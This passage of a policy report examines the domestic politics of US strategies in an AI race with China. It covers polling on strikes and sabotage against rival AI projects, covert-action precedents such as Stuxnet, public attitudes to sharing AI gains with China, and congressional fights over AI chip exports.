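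Support also depended on what pollsters asked. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) compares two surveys from November. The Reagan Institute asked about "military actions" without mentioning Trump, and 45 percent approved while 50 percent disapproved. Only 26 percent approved when Reuters/Ipsos asked about Trump's handling of Iran. In the Reagan survey, 55 percent favoured expanding air and naval operations if no ground troops went in, including a third of those who disapproved of the military action so far. But 69 percent thought a president should need Congress's approval before a sustained campaign.

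Sabotaging AI would have some advantages with these voters, since it would not require an invasion. A single successful strike might cause a president as little trouble as the June 2025 strike did. But a rival can rebuild a data centre, and might keep copies of its models elsewhere. If holding the rival back took repeated attacks, the politics would look more like those of 2026. A president could probably continue the attacks for months against the wishes of voters and both chambers of Congress, though voters might punish his party at the next election.

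### A target that can hit back

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it still killed American soldiers and pushed up the price of fuel. China has more than 600 warheads by the Pentagon's estimate. It also refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for cars, electronics and weapons. It could restrict exports of them, as it did in 2025. American voters seem to have little patience for that kind of pressure. In a YouGov poll before the midterms, 56 percent said the government should prioritize avoiding price rises over achieving Trump's goals in Iran, and 22 percent said the opposite, according to UA.News' *Poll* (2026).

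China could also retaliate with sabotage of its own. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a stand-off based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. If that is right, an American president who attacked a Chinese data centre would put American ones at risk.

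The same work lists precedents for sabotaging a dangerous programme: the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea. None closely resembles an attack on China. Germany was already at war with the Allies, so sabotage could hardly have provoked it, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Reuters reported in 2015 that an attempt to use malware similar to that used against Iran on North Korea's nuclear programme had failed because the attackers could not reach the machines.

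A closer precedent is the attack on China's nuclear programme that the United States seriously considered in the early 1960s but never carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this episode to support their view that fear can drive states to preventive action. John F. Kennedy's administration sounded out the Soviet Union about the idea, without success. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against attacking without provocation, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Washington held back when China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it would presumably be at least as cautious now that China can.

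Nuclear weapons change the calculation even if a leader thinks China would almost certainly not use them. In the earlier example, the leader would lose 10 points by letting the rival's project proceed and 15 by attacking it openly. If a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 points and the attack has a 1 percent chance of starting one, the expected loss from attacking rises by 10 points to 25. An audience cost of 6 would have been enough to make the leader carry out the original threat, but now it would have to be more than 15.

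Some analysts fear that advanced AI would weaken nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding a rival's submarines or stopping its missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. They add that even mistaken fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A Chinese government with such fears might see an attack on its data centres as the start of a larger war.

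### Threatening in private

The previous examples assume that a leader makes the threat in public. This commits him to it, but also makes it harder for the other side to concede, because its leader would be seen submitting to a foreigner. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) models a crisis in which both governments have domestic audiences. He finds that a private threat can be as effective as a public one even when the target believes it less, because the target's leader can concede without being punished at home.

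For example, suppose a government would lose 10 points by abandoning its AI project and 20 if a rival attacked. After a private warning, it stops if it thinks an attack is more than 50 percent likely. After a public warning, the humiliation of stopping would raise that loss from 10 points to 15, so it stops only if it thinks an attack is more than 75 percent likely. If it puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent after a private warning and 70 percent after a public one, the private threat succeeds and the public one fails, even though the public one is more believable.

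Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt privately warned the British government, which still conducted Canada's foreign policy, that if a tribunal failed to agree, he would draw the line himself, by force if necessary. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the three Americans. Canadians were furious, but the British government could present the result as a legal decision.

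A Chinese leader who received a private warning about an AI project could similarly announce that he was pausing it for safety reasons, or moving the chips to something more useful. An American president would find this harder, because too many people in companies, agencies and congressional offices would know that a large project had stopped, and some would talk to reporters.

A private threat also has to be believable without an audience at home. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites Anne Sartori's argument that governments avoid bluffing in diplomacy because they need others to believe them next time. This gives a private warning some weight, but probably less when the stakes are very high. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the contest for good has little reason to protect its reputation for later disputes.

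Private messages may nonetheless be clearer than public ones. The political scientists Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min studied more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, using statistical methods to compare Soviet statements with the White House's judgement of Soviet resolve. Private statements influenced that judgement more than public ones did, because public statements contained so much noise. Material actions influenced it most. They also warn that talks between heads of government are less likely to stay private, which encourages both leaders to posture. A warning about AI might therefore work better through intelligence officials than at a summit.

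### Covert attacks that both sides keep quiet about

Covert action can also show that a government is serious. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that a rival's leaders often detect operations that their public knows nothing about, and can judge the attacker's resolve by the resources it has used and the risks it has taken. The risks are retaliation and a scandal at home if the operation comes to light. For cyber sabotage, the resources would include undisclosed software flaws, which may be useless once the victim finds and fixes them.

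Sabotage deters a rival only if the rival realises it was attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest causing unexplained faults in chips and training data. Such faults might delay a project, but engineers who blame a bad batch of chips will not conclude that they should stop. To deter, the saboteur would have to give up some secrecy, perhaps by sending a private message afterwards.

The best-known example of this kind of sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers elsewhere. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but they disagree about how much it delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

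Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. According to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, the operation began under George W. Bush, who urged Barack Obama to continue it, and Obama did. It therefore survived a change of party in the White House, which an expensive public programme might not have done. Very few people had to agree to it, and voters could not object because they did not know about it.

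When Sanger's account appeared in 2012, some legislators were angrier about the leak than about the attack. The Justice Department investigated the leak, and a retired general, James Cartwright, later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. There is no sign that the revelation did Obama much harm with voters, who re-elected him that November.

Stuxnet did not lead to a war either, although Iran may have retaliated. Hackers disrupted the websites of large American banks in 2012 and 2013, and the United States later charged seven Iranians over the attacks. The attacks caused inconvenience and expense, but no deaths. Iran could limit its response partly because it had played down the damage from Stuxnet, so its public saw little to avenge.

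Secrecy worked even better for Israel in 2007. On 6 September its aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American and Israeli intelligence had identified as a nuclear reactor. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, had asked Bush to attack it, but Bush refused, partly because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Israel then acted alone and did not announce the strike. Its planners thought that Bashar al-Assad would avoid retaliating if nobody forced him to admit the loss.

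They were right. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, denied that it had been building a reactor, and cleared the site. Israel's military censors stopped local journalists from reporting the attack on their own authority, and the government did not confirm it until 2018. Olmert also lost some of the credit at home because of the silence. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, broke the silence within two weeks by saying on television that he had known about the operation and had congratulated the prime minister.

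Assad had his own reasons to stay quiet. Complaining would have meant explaining why he was secretly building a reactor, and his army was much weaker than Israel's. A Chinese leader whose flagship data centre had failed might also prefer to call it an accident, but a government that publishes its AI plans and boasts of its progress has less to hide.

Rivals of similar strength have sometimes cooperated to keep a fight secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew planes with Chinese or North Korean markings in combat against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet because it feared the public would demand a wider war. Carson describes this as a kind of tacit collusion, in which both governments hide a fight from their own people to keep it limited.

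### How the attacked public responds

Several experiments help explain why a victim might find it easier to hold back after a covert or digital attack. In a survey reported in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had some Americans read about a cyberattack on the United States and others about a conventional or nuclear attack with comparable effects. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done about as much damage as the other attacks.

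This would favour a saboteur who used hackers instead of missiles, and it supports Hendrycks and colleagues' preference for building up cyberattack capacity. But the finding comes from people who read a short description of an attack. A power plant failure that left a city without heating in winter might provoke much more anger, and television would show the suffering whatever had caused it.

Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023) studied why some attacks provoke less demand for retaliation. Their survey experiment varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, how certain the government was about who was responsible, and how soon it found out. They argue that covertness matters more than the weapon or the damage, and they found less support for retaliation when the attack was highly covert.

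That suggests that a physical operation can also limit the risk of escalation if nobody can prove who did it. An explosion at a substation with no clear culprit may produce less public pressure than a cyberattack that the victim traces within a day. But this benefit can disappear later if investigators find new evidence or someone in the attacker's own government leaks.

The victim's government would also need to control the news, which China's largely can. In the United States, a listed company generally has to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material to investors, although the attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds. Beijing could therefore absorb American sabotage quietly, while an American president might face reporters' questions about Chinese sabotage before deciding how to respond.

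Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) studied what Chinese leaders can do once a crisis has become public. They gave a national sample in China a hypothetical scenario in which China confronts Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese government decides not to use force, and different respondents read different justifications for that decision.

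Several justifications reduced disapproval of backing down. The government could appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation, point to the harm that war would do to economic development, accept mediation by the United Nations, or impose economic sanctions instead of using force. Backing down in the face of an American military threat increased disapproval.

This result is awkward for a sabotage strategy, which relies on a foreign threat to make China stop. A Chinese leader who halted a project after a public American ultimatum would have the justification his public likes least. He would do better if he could cite an international agreement on AI safety or the project's cost. Quek and Johnston's respondents were thinking about islands, which many Chinese people regard as stolen territory, and they might care less about an AI training run. But the government has told the public for years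 that technology is central to China's rise, so an American order to stop would probably cause offence too.

### What secrecy gives up

A secret campaign can succeed where an open one would do a leader too much harm, but it lacks the public commitment that makes him follow through. Suppose the leader who would lose 10 points if the rival's project went ahead has a covert option with a 60 percent chance of stopping it. If he would lose 5 points by using it, counting the risks of exposure and retaliation, his expected loss is 5 plus 40 percent of 10, or 9. That is less than the 10 he would lose by doing nothing, so he will attack even without pressure from voters.

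If the rival improves its defences and cuts the covert operation's chance of success to 40 percent, his expected loss rises to 11 and the operation is no longer worthwhile. He has made no public threat that would push him into an open attack, so the rival's project goes ahead.

Defences against sabotage may well improve. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over a race but warn that AI could make surveillance much better and covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If developers also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable. A president would then have only the methods that voters punish most.

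Secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to judge how likely an attack is. Foreign governments know little about a classified cyber programme, so they may underestimate it and carry on building. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might not know that a clandestine cyberattack had already compromised its systems, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

A government can reduce these problems by telling its rival in private what it would attack and roughly how. Hendrycks and colleagues want the steps of escalation to be clearly communicated, which a government can do without telling the public. But voters cannot hold the government to a threat it made in private.

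Only a small circle of legislators would oversee the attacks. American law requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees or, in extraordinary circumstances, only eight senior legislators. In 2018 Congress classed much secret military hacking as ordinary military activity, which exempts it from the rule on written approval. The Pentagon must instead notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations, usually within 48 hours afterwards.

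Those legislators can object in private, but they cannot tell voters what they have learned. The 60-day limit of the War Powers Resolution would probably not help them either. Hawley argued in November 2026 that the continuing operation against Iran did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, and Obama's lawyers made much the same argument about the bombing of Libya in 2011. A president could make that argument more easily about hackers who never left the United States.

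Weak oversight helps a sabotage programme to start and to outlast the president who began it, as Stuxnet did. It also means nobody has tested whether the public would support the programme if it escalated. If China discovered the attacks and retaliated against American power stations, Congress and the voters might first learn about the campaign when the president asked them to support a war over it.

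## Public attitudes to sharing AI gains with a rival

An American president can hide a sabotage programme from voters for years, but a yearly payment to China would need an open vote in Congress. No president has proposed such a payment, so much of the evidence on how voters might react comes from foreign aid, which also gives taxpayers' money to people who cannot vote in American elections. Voters would probably be less willing to share AI gains with China than to fund aid, because aid goes mostly to poor countries or allies, and few Americans see China as either.

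### Who supports foreign aid

Milner and Tingley (2009) found in *The Political Economy of U.S. Foreign Aid* that the economy and political leanings of a member's district both helped predict votes on aid in the House of Representatives from 1979 to 2003, and that this pattern barely changed over the period. The finding contradicts a claim often made by people who study aid, that it has no constituency, meaning no stable group of voters or legislators who want it.

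They explain the economic part with trade theory. Poor countries tend to spend aid on goods that rich countries make with a lot of capital and skilled labour, such as machinery. The extra demand raises the price of those goods, so the owners and workers of the firms that make them gain, while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. Some of the money also goes directly to American contractors, and in the mid-1990s districts with more capital won more of these contracts. In 1995 Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said that Caterpillar, which makes bulldozers in Illinois, estimated that it earned $250 million a year from projects funded by development banks.

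Ideology also mattered, as left-leaning districts were more willing to support economic aid. Organised lobbies had less influence than the interests of ordinary constituents, most of whom pay no attention to aid. Milner and Tingley think legislators take account of those constituents anyway, because an opponent could bring up their vote on aid at the next election. In a companion article, *Who Supports Global Economic Engagement?*, they found that domestic economic interests influence votes on aid as much as votes on trade.

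An AI-sharing scheme could win supporters in the same way. If Washington gave China $10 billion a year in cash, American companies would have little reason to defend the scheme. If it paid in credit for American cloud computing, the money would return as revenue to companies with data centres in Virginia and Texas, which would soon lobby those states' members of Congress to support the scheme. But computing power helps China build its own AI far more directly than cash does, so the safest form of sharing may have the least support in Congress.

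### Why people think aid costs so much

In February 2025, KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked Americans what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. The average answer was 26 percent, while the true figure is about 1 percent. At first 58 percent of respondents said the country spends too much on aid, but only 34 percent still said so after learning the real share.

People tend to overestimate small percentages, including the size of minority groups, so part of their overestimate of foreign aid is not specific to aid. Vanessa Williamson, a political scientist, also found in 2019 that many Americans count military spending abroad as foreign aid, which makes their guesses less absurd. And politicians argue about aid far more than its size would justify. Milner and Tingley note that in the 1990s aid took about 0.5 percent of the budget, while farm income support and higher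 education took about 0.9 percent each.

The KFF result suggests that a president could reduce opposition to an AI payment by explaining how small it was. But KFF's respondents heard the correct figure from a pollster and heard no opposing argument. In an election campaign, an opponent would leave out the percentage and say "$10 billion for Beijing". Voters who object to paying a rival at all would not care much about the percentage.

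### The end of USAID

John F. Kennedy founded the US Agency for International Development, or USAID, in 1961, and it survived every change of party in the White House until 2025. Donald Trump froze most foreign aid on the day he returned to office. In March his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what was left. Later that month Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved. Only two Republican senators voted against the cut.

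Some supporters of foreign aid fought the cuts, which suggests that aid does have a domestic constituency. Senators made the administration drop a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the programme George W. Bush started to treat HIV abroad. Republicans from Kansas tried to save Food for Peace, which buys American crops for hungry countries, by moving it to the Department of Agriculture. In early 2026 Congress approved roughly $50 billion for diplomacy and aid, well above what Trump had requested.

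Milner and Tingley studied how members of Congress vote on the floor, but for the first six months there was no such vote. The administration stopped paying, and aid's supporters had to find a way to make it start again. They had enough influence to protect a few popular programmes but not the agency.

A president ended USAID's programmes even though Congress had funded the agency for sixty years. A programme that paid a rival would have no equivalent of the Kansas wheat farmers or HIV patients who could plead for USAID. China's leaders would have to consider this before accepting a promise of annual payments, because it affects the chance that the payments arrive, which is *r* in the calculation at the start of this report.

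### When the rival gains more

Few recipients of aid are strong enough to threaten the United States. With China, voters may also care about relative gains, meaning how much one side gains compared with the other. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, expressed this in 1988 with a simple formula. If a country gains *V* from a deal and its partner gains *W*, the deal is worth

*V* − *k* (*W* − *V*)

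to the country, where *k* measures how much it minds the gap. Grieco expected *k* to be larger when the partner is an adversary. He was writing about governments, but the formula works for a voter too.

Under a hypothetical agreement, both countries limit their largest AI projects and the United States pays China part of its AI revenue. Compared with a race, America gains $100 billion a year, because it runs fewer risks and wastes less money. China gains $300 billion. A voter with a *k* of 0 cares only about America's gain and supports the deal. A voter with a *k* of 0.6 subtracts 0.6 times the $200 billion gap between the two gains, which leaves a value of −$20 billion. She opposes the deal, although it makes her country richer.

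Negotiators could try to win her over by cutting the payment. The two countries would gain $400 billion between them, and she would accept any split that gave America at least $109 billion. But if China's leaders will not stop for less than $295 billion, at most $105 billion is left for America. That is $4 billion less than she would accept, so the deal fails and both countries lose their gains.

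Whether real voters think like this depends on how researchers ask them. Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) asked American leaders and ordinary citizens about hypothetical trade deals. Most of the leaders judged the deals much as an economist would, by whether the United States would benefit. Most of the public also cared about how the two sides divided the gains. Some worried that a partner might use its gains to become a threat, and some wanted the weaker country to do well. If that difference persists, officials negotiating a sharing deal may not realise how much voters will mind China's share.

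Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, found less concern about relative gains. They asked 2,350 Americans about a trade policy that would create or destroy jobs at home and in a partner country. When America gained jobs, average support was almost the same whether the partner lost jobs (2.78 on a four-point scale) or gained them too (2.74).

But two groups liked the policy better when the partner lost: people who had said months earlier that trade helps one country's workers at the expense of the other's, and people who value hierarchy over equality. Mutz and Kim compare this attitude to a folk tale in which God offers a peasant any wish, on condition that his neighbour receives twice as much, and the peasant asks to lose an eye so that his neighbour will lose both.

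Mutz and Kim's average result is less reassuring for an AI deal than it looks, because they did not test a deal in which a named rival gained more. The partner was an unnamed country, and when both sides gained, they gained about equally. Brutger and Rathbun (2020) come closer to that case in *Fair Play?*, where they found that Americans prefer deals in which both sides give up and gain equal amounts, and react especially badly when the United States ends up relatively worse off. Respondents did not feel the same sense of injustice when the United States gained more. The voter in the example would therefore probably object to a 100–300 split much more than to a 300–100 one.

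The way politicians talk about AI could increase public opposition to sharing its gains with a rival. In *How Much Is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee (2020) surveyed Americans and Canadians and found that respondents valued their own country's jobs more than foreigners' jobs, especially if they saw trade as a competition. To justify payments to China, a president would have to explain that the AI race was dangerous, which would remind voters that China was their competitor.

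Voters also resist accepting even a small domestic loss for a large foreign gain. In one version of Mutz and Kim's experiment, a single American lost a job and 1,000 people in the partner country gained one. Only 22 percent of respondents were in favour. Many explained that Americans must look after their own people first, some without any hostility to foreigners.

### What Americans think about AI and China

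No published poll seems to have asked Americans directly whether they would share wealth from AI with China, or any other adversary, in return for restraint. The closest question is in YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), which asked 1,068 adult citizens in May whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies. Ten percent said they should, 53 percent said they should not, and 36 percent were unsure. Democrats were only slightly more willing than Republicans, but views differed widely by age. Among people under 30, 23 percent were in favour and 34 percent against, while among those over 65, 5 percent were in favour and 66 percent against.

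The next question in the survey asked about medical research, which 39 percent favoured sharing with China and 31 percent opposed. Many people who don't want to share AI research with China therefore do not oppose sharing medical research. An offer of medicines that American AI had helped to discover might start with far more support than an offer of the AI itself, but the medicines would be worth less to a government that fears losing a military contest.

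Opposition is just as broad when the question is about hardware. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters in early May, 58 percent favoured banning all sales of AI chips to China, 33 percent favoured selling only less advanced chips, and 9 percent were willing to sell the best ones. American Compass is a conservative think tank that campaigns for a complete ban, which Congress was also debating. The wording does not look badly slanted, because the survey gave arguments for both sides and offered everyone the middle option. But it also told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips, which may have made a ban look more worthwhile.

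A sponsor with no such campaign found similar results. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) draws on two surveys of just over 1,000 adults each, run with NPR and Ipsos in March and May. In these surveys, 69 percent supported prohibiting American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, with support at 87 percent among Republicans and 61 percent among Democrats.

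Yet most Americans favour making deals with China. A week before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, American Compass asked whether he should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Respondents preferred cooperation by 66 percent to 12. Even "China hawks", whom American Compass defines as people who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports, preferred it by 55 to 24. The Chicago Council found that 72 percent favoured lowering tariffs on Chinese goods if China bought more American farm products.

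Third Way, a centrist group that advises Democrats, found similar attitudes in a poll of 1,000 registered voters (Sagatelova and Guha 2026, *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*). Sixty-nine percent wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, instead of trying to stop it at every turn, though that is an easy statement to agree with. The same voters ranked protecting jobs and supply chains among their top priorities for the relationship.

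These results are consistent if voters like exchanges when they can see what America gets. Soybean sales and cheaper imports are visible. A sharing deal would mainly reduce the chance of catastrophe, and if it worked, voters would see only that no catastrophe had happened. Critics could then say that China had taken the money for not doing something it would never have done anyway.

Giving China cash might be no easier to defend than giving it technology. The Chicago Council found that 56 percent of Americans saw China's growing economic power as the greater threat, while only 29 percent chose its military power. Cash would add to the economic power that most worries the public, even if experts consider it the harmless part of a sharing deal.

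Polls on American leadership in AI disagree less than their headlines suggest. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed that June thought American leadership was extremely or very important. Another 34 percent thought it was somewhat important, and many of them might have picked a 6 or 7 in RAND's survey.

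The American Compass survey let respondents say that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter chose that answer, and only half said that winning was important. Many people may therefore call leadership important in other polls because nobody has offered them another way to think about it.

Americans also seem willing to give up some of their AI lead over China for safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A year earlier, the firm found that majorities wanted to keep that lead and to slow China down, so voters want both safety and the lead but favor safety when the two conflict.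 Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers that lobbies for limits on AI.

These voters were choosing rules for American companies, not agreeing to pay China, and they may support the rules partly because they distrust those companies. Voters are more divided over cooperating with other countries. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51 percent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted the United States to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

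In 2018, researchers asked Americans whether their country should make a serious effort to work with China to prevent an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that respondents, on average, weakly agreed with this and also weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China. Reading a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced support for military investment, but messages about national strength or common humanity had little effect.

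That result is mildly encouraging for a sharing deal, but the question's examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, and nobody had to pay for them. The question is also eight years old, and far more Americans have since used AI or worried about losing their jobs to it.

Many Americans don't believe their country has the lead in AI that a sharing deal would assume. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and the rest saw no difference or were unsure. In a poll by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), nearly two-thirds thought China's power already equalled or exceeded America's. Such voters might welcome limits on a race they expect to lose, but they might also see a payment to a stronger rival as tribute.

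Existing polls cannot settle whether the public would support sharing AI gains with China, because none specifies what China would do in return. A voter who opposes giving away AI research might agree to share revenue if inspectors could confirm that China had closed its largest training projects. The polls also don't specify a price or show how opinion would change after six months of hostile advertising. More than a third of YouGov's respondents had no view on sharing AI research, so both sides could still persuade many people.

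### Demands for a share at home

Voters who expect AI to hurt them will probably want compensation before they consider sharing gains with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens early in the year and found that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected a negative one. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 64 percent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

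According to JUST Capital, a non-profit that ranks companies on how they treat workers and the public, 65 percent of Americans think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. The figure is 75 percent among Democrats and 62 percent among Republicans. In most groups, the most popular method was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports a June survey by the research firm Verasight in which nearly seven in ten supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64 percent when respondents learned that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders.

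These are surprisingly large majorities for such radical policies, and they show that redistributing AI wealth is popular in itself. But redistributing it at home could make it harder to send any of it abroad. If a tax on AI companies raised $300 billion a year and the government divided it equally among about 270 million adults, each would receive around $1,100. Giving 5 percent of the revenue to China would shrink every cheque by about $55. The $15 billion would otherwise be an obscure item in a budget of several trillion dollars, but the cheques would let an opponent tell each voter exactly how much less she received because of China.

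Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. Alaskans were angry even though the money stayed in the state, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full dividend.

A generous payment at home might still make voters more willing to share abroad. Several of Mutz and Kim's respondents said Americans should help foreigners once their own needs were met. If they meant it, a president would do better to establish the domestic dividend first and propose the Chinese payment later, from new revenue, so that nobody's cheque shrank. But those respondents were thinking of people poorer than themselves. An American who has lost her job to AI may not feel that her own needs have been met, and may not think the Chinese government needs help.

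AI might cause unemployment before it produces enough taxable profit to pay for a large dividend, and the most dangerous part of the race could come in the same period. If so, the government would be asking voters to support payments to China when they had the least reason to feel generous.

### Chinese opinion

If a Chinese company took the lead in AI, Beijing would face the same problem as Washington. Chinese citizens have complained before about aid to other countries. In November 2011 an overloaded school minibus crashed in Gansu, one of China's poorest provinces, killing 19 young children and two adults. Days later the government donated 23 school buses to Macedonia. Many Chinese people asked online why foreign children should get safe buses first.

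Similar complaints followed in 2018, when Xi Jinping promised $60 billion in finance to African countries. Critics used a phrase for "scattering money" that sounds like a crude insult in Chinese, and censors removed it. That summer police broke into the home of Sun Wenguang, a retired professor, while he was criticising China's spending in Africa live on Voice of America.

Online anger does not show what most people think, and the government could censor it and still keep its promises to Africa. But the censorship suggests that officials considered the subject sensitive. China has hundreds of millions of people on low incomes, and paying a much richer United States to slow down would be far harder to justify than building a railway in Kenya. The leadership would probably call such a payment something else or not disclose it.

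China is more likely to be offered a share than to offer one, at least while American companies have the lead. Its public would then care about how the deal looked. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) presents results from China Pulse, a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults that the centre ran with Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 57 percent predicted that the trade dispute with the United States would end in a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides. Another 29 percent expected the United States to make great concessions, and 5 percent expected China to.

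The Carter Center reads this as an expectation of equal treatment, and says so in its title. But respondents were asked what they thought would happen, not what they would insist on. Other answers better support the centre's reading. If the United States started another trade war, 62 percent wanted China to retaliate even at a cost to its own economy. Asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chips, 40 percent chose limits on rare earth exports, 35 percent chose more investment in Chinese chip-making, and 4 percent chose negotiation.

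People in China may hesitate to contradict their government in a survey, so the results may overstate agreement with it. Still, 73 percent called the United States a threat to China's security, and people who feel threatened may not trust an American offer to pay China to stop work on a technology that the United States keeps developing. Beijing could present the money as an American concession, and 29 percent already expect American concessions on trade. It would find it harder to explain why China had to accept limits or inspections that the United States did not face.

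The two publics also misread each other. The Chicago Council found that 78 percent of Americans believe China wants to dominate the world. In its 2025 survey with the Carter Center, 41 percent of Chinese respondents wanted their country to be the dominant world leader, and 48 percent wanted it to share leadership. Americans who expect China to use every gain to dominate will want a deal in which China gains less, which Chinese citizens who expect equality will see as an insult.

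A common fund that both countries paid into and could draw from would suit Chinese expectations better than a payment from Washington. It would also suit the preference for equal exchange that Brutger and Rathbun found among Americans. But if China had much less AI revenue to contribute, American politicians would soon point out that the United States was paying for most of the fund.

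## Congress and the sale of AI chips to China, 2025–2026

Since 2025 Donald Trump's administration has allowed China to buy some American AI chips. Members of both parties attacked the sales, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to restricting them by law. Yet the sales ought to be easier to defend at home than a payment to Beijing, because China pays for the chips and the American government claims a share of the revenue.

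### Chips for a share of the revenue

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company. The US government has restricted their export to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it too, which stopped sales. The administration reversed the decision in July. In August, Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China, and that he had first asked for 20. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement raised little money because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

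Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, which attracts measures that might fail alone because Congress has passed it every year for half a century. Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. A year later, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him.

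In December 2025, the month GAIN AI failed, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Commerce Department, which issues export licences, had until then refused such sales by default. In January 2026 it published a rule that let it consider each sale separately, and the government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The administration did not need a vote in Congress for the sales, the rule or the revenue share.

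### What the licences allowed

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records public on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He did this under a power in the export-control law. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000.

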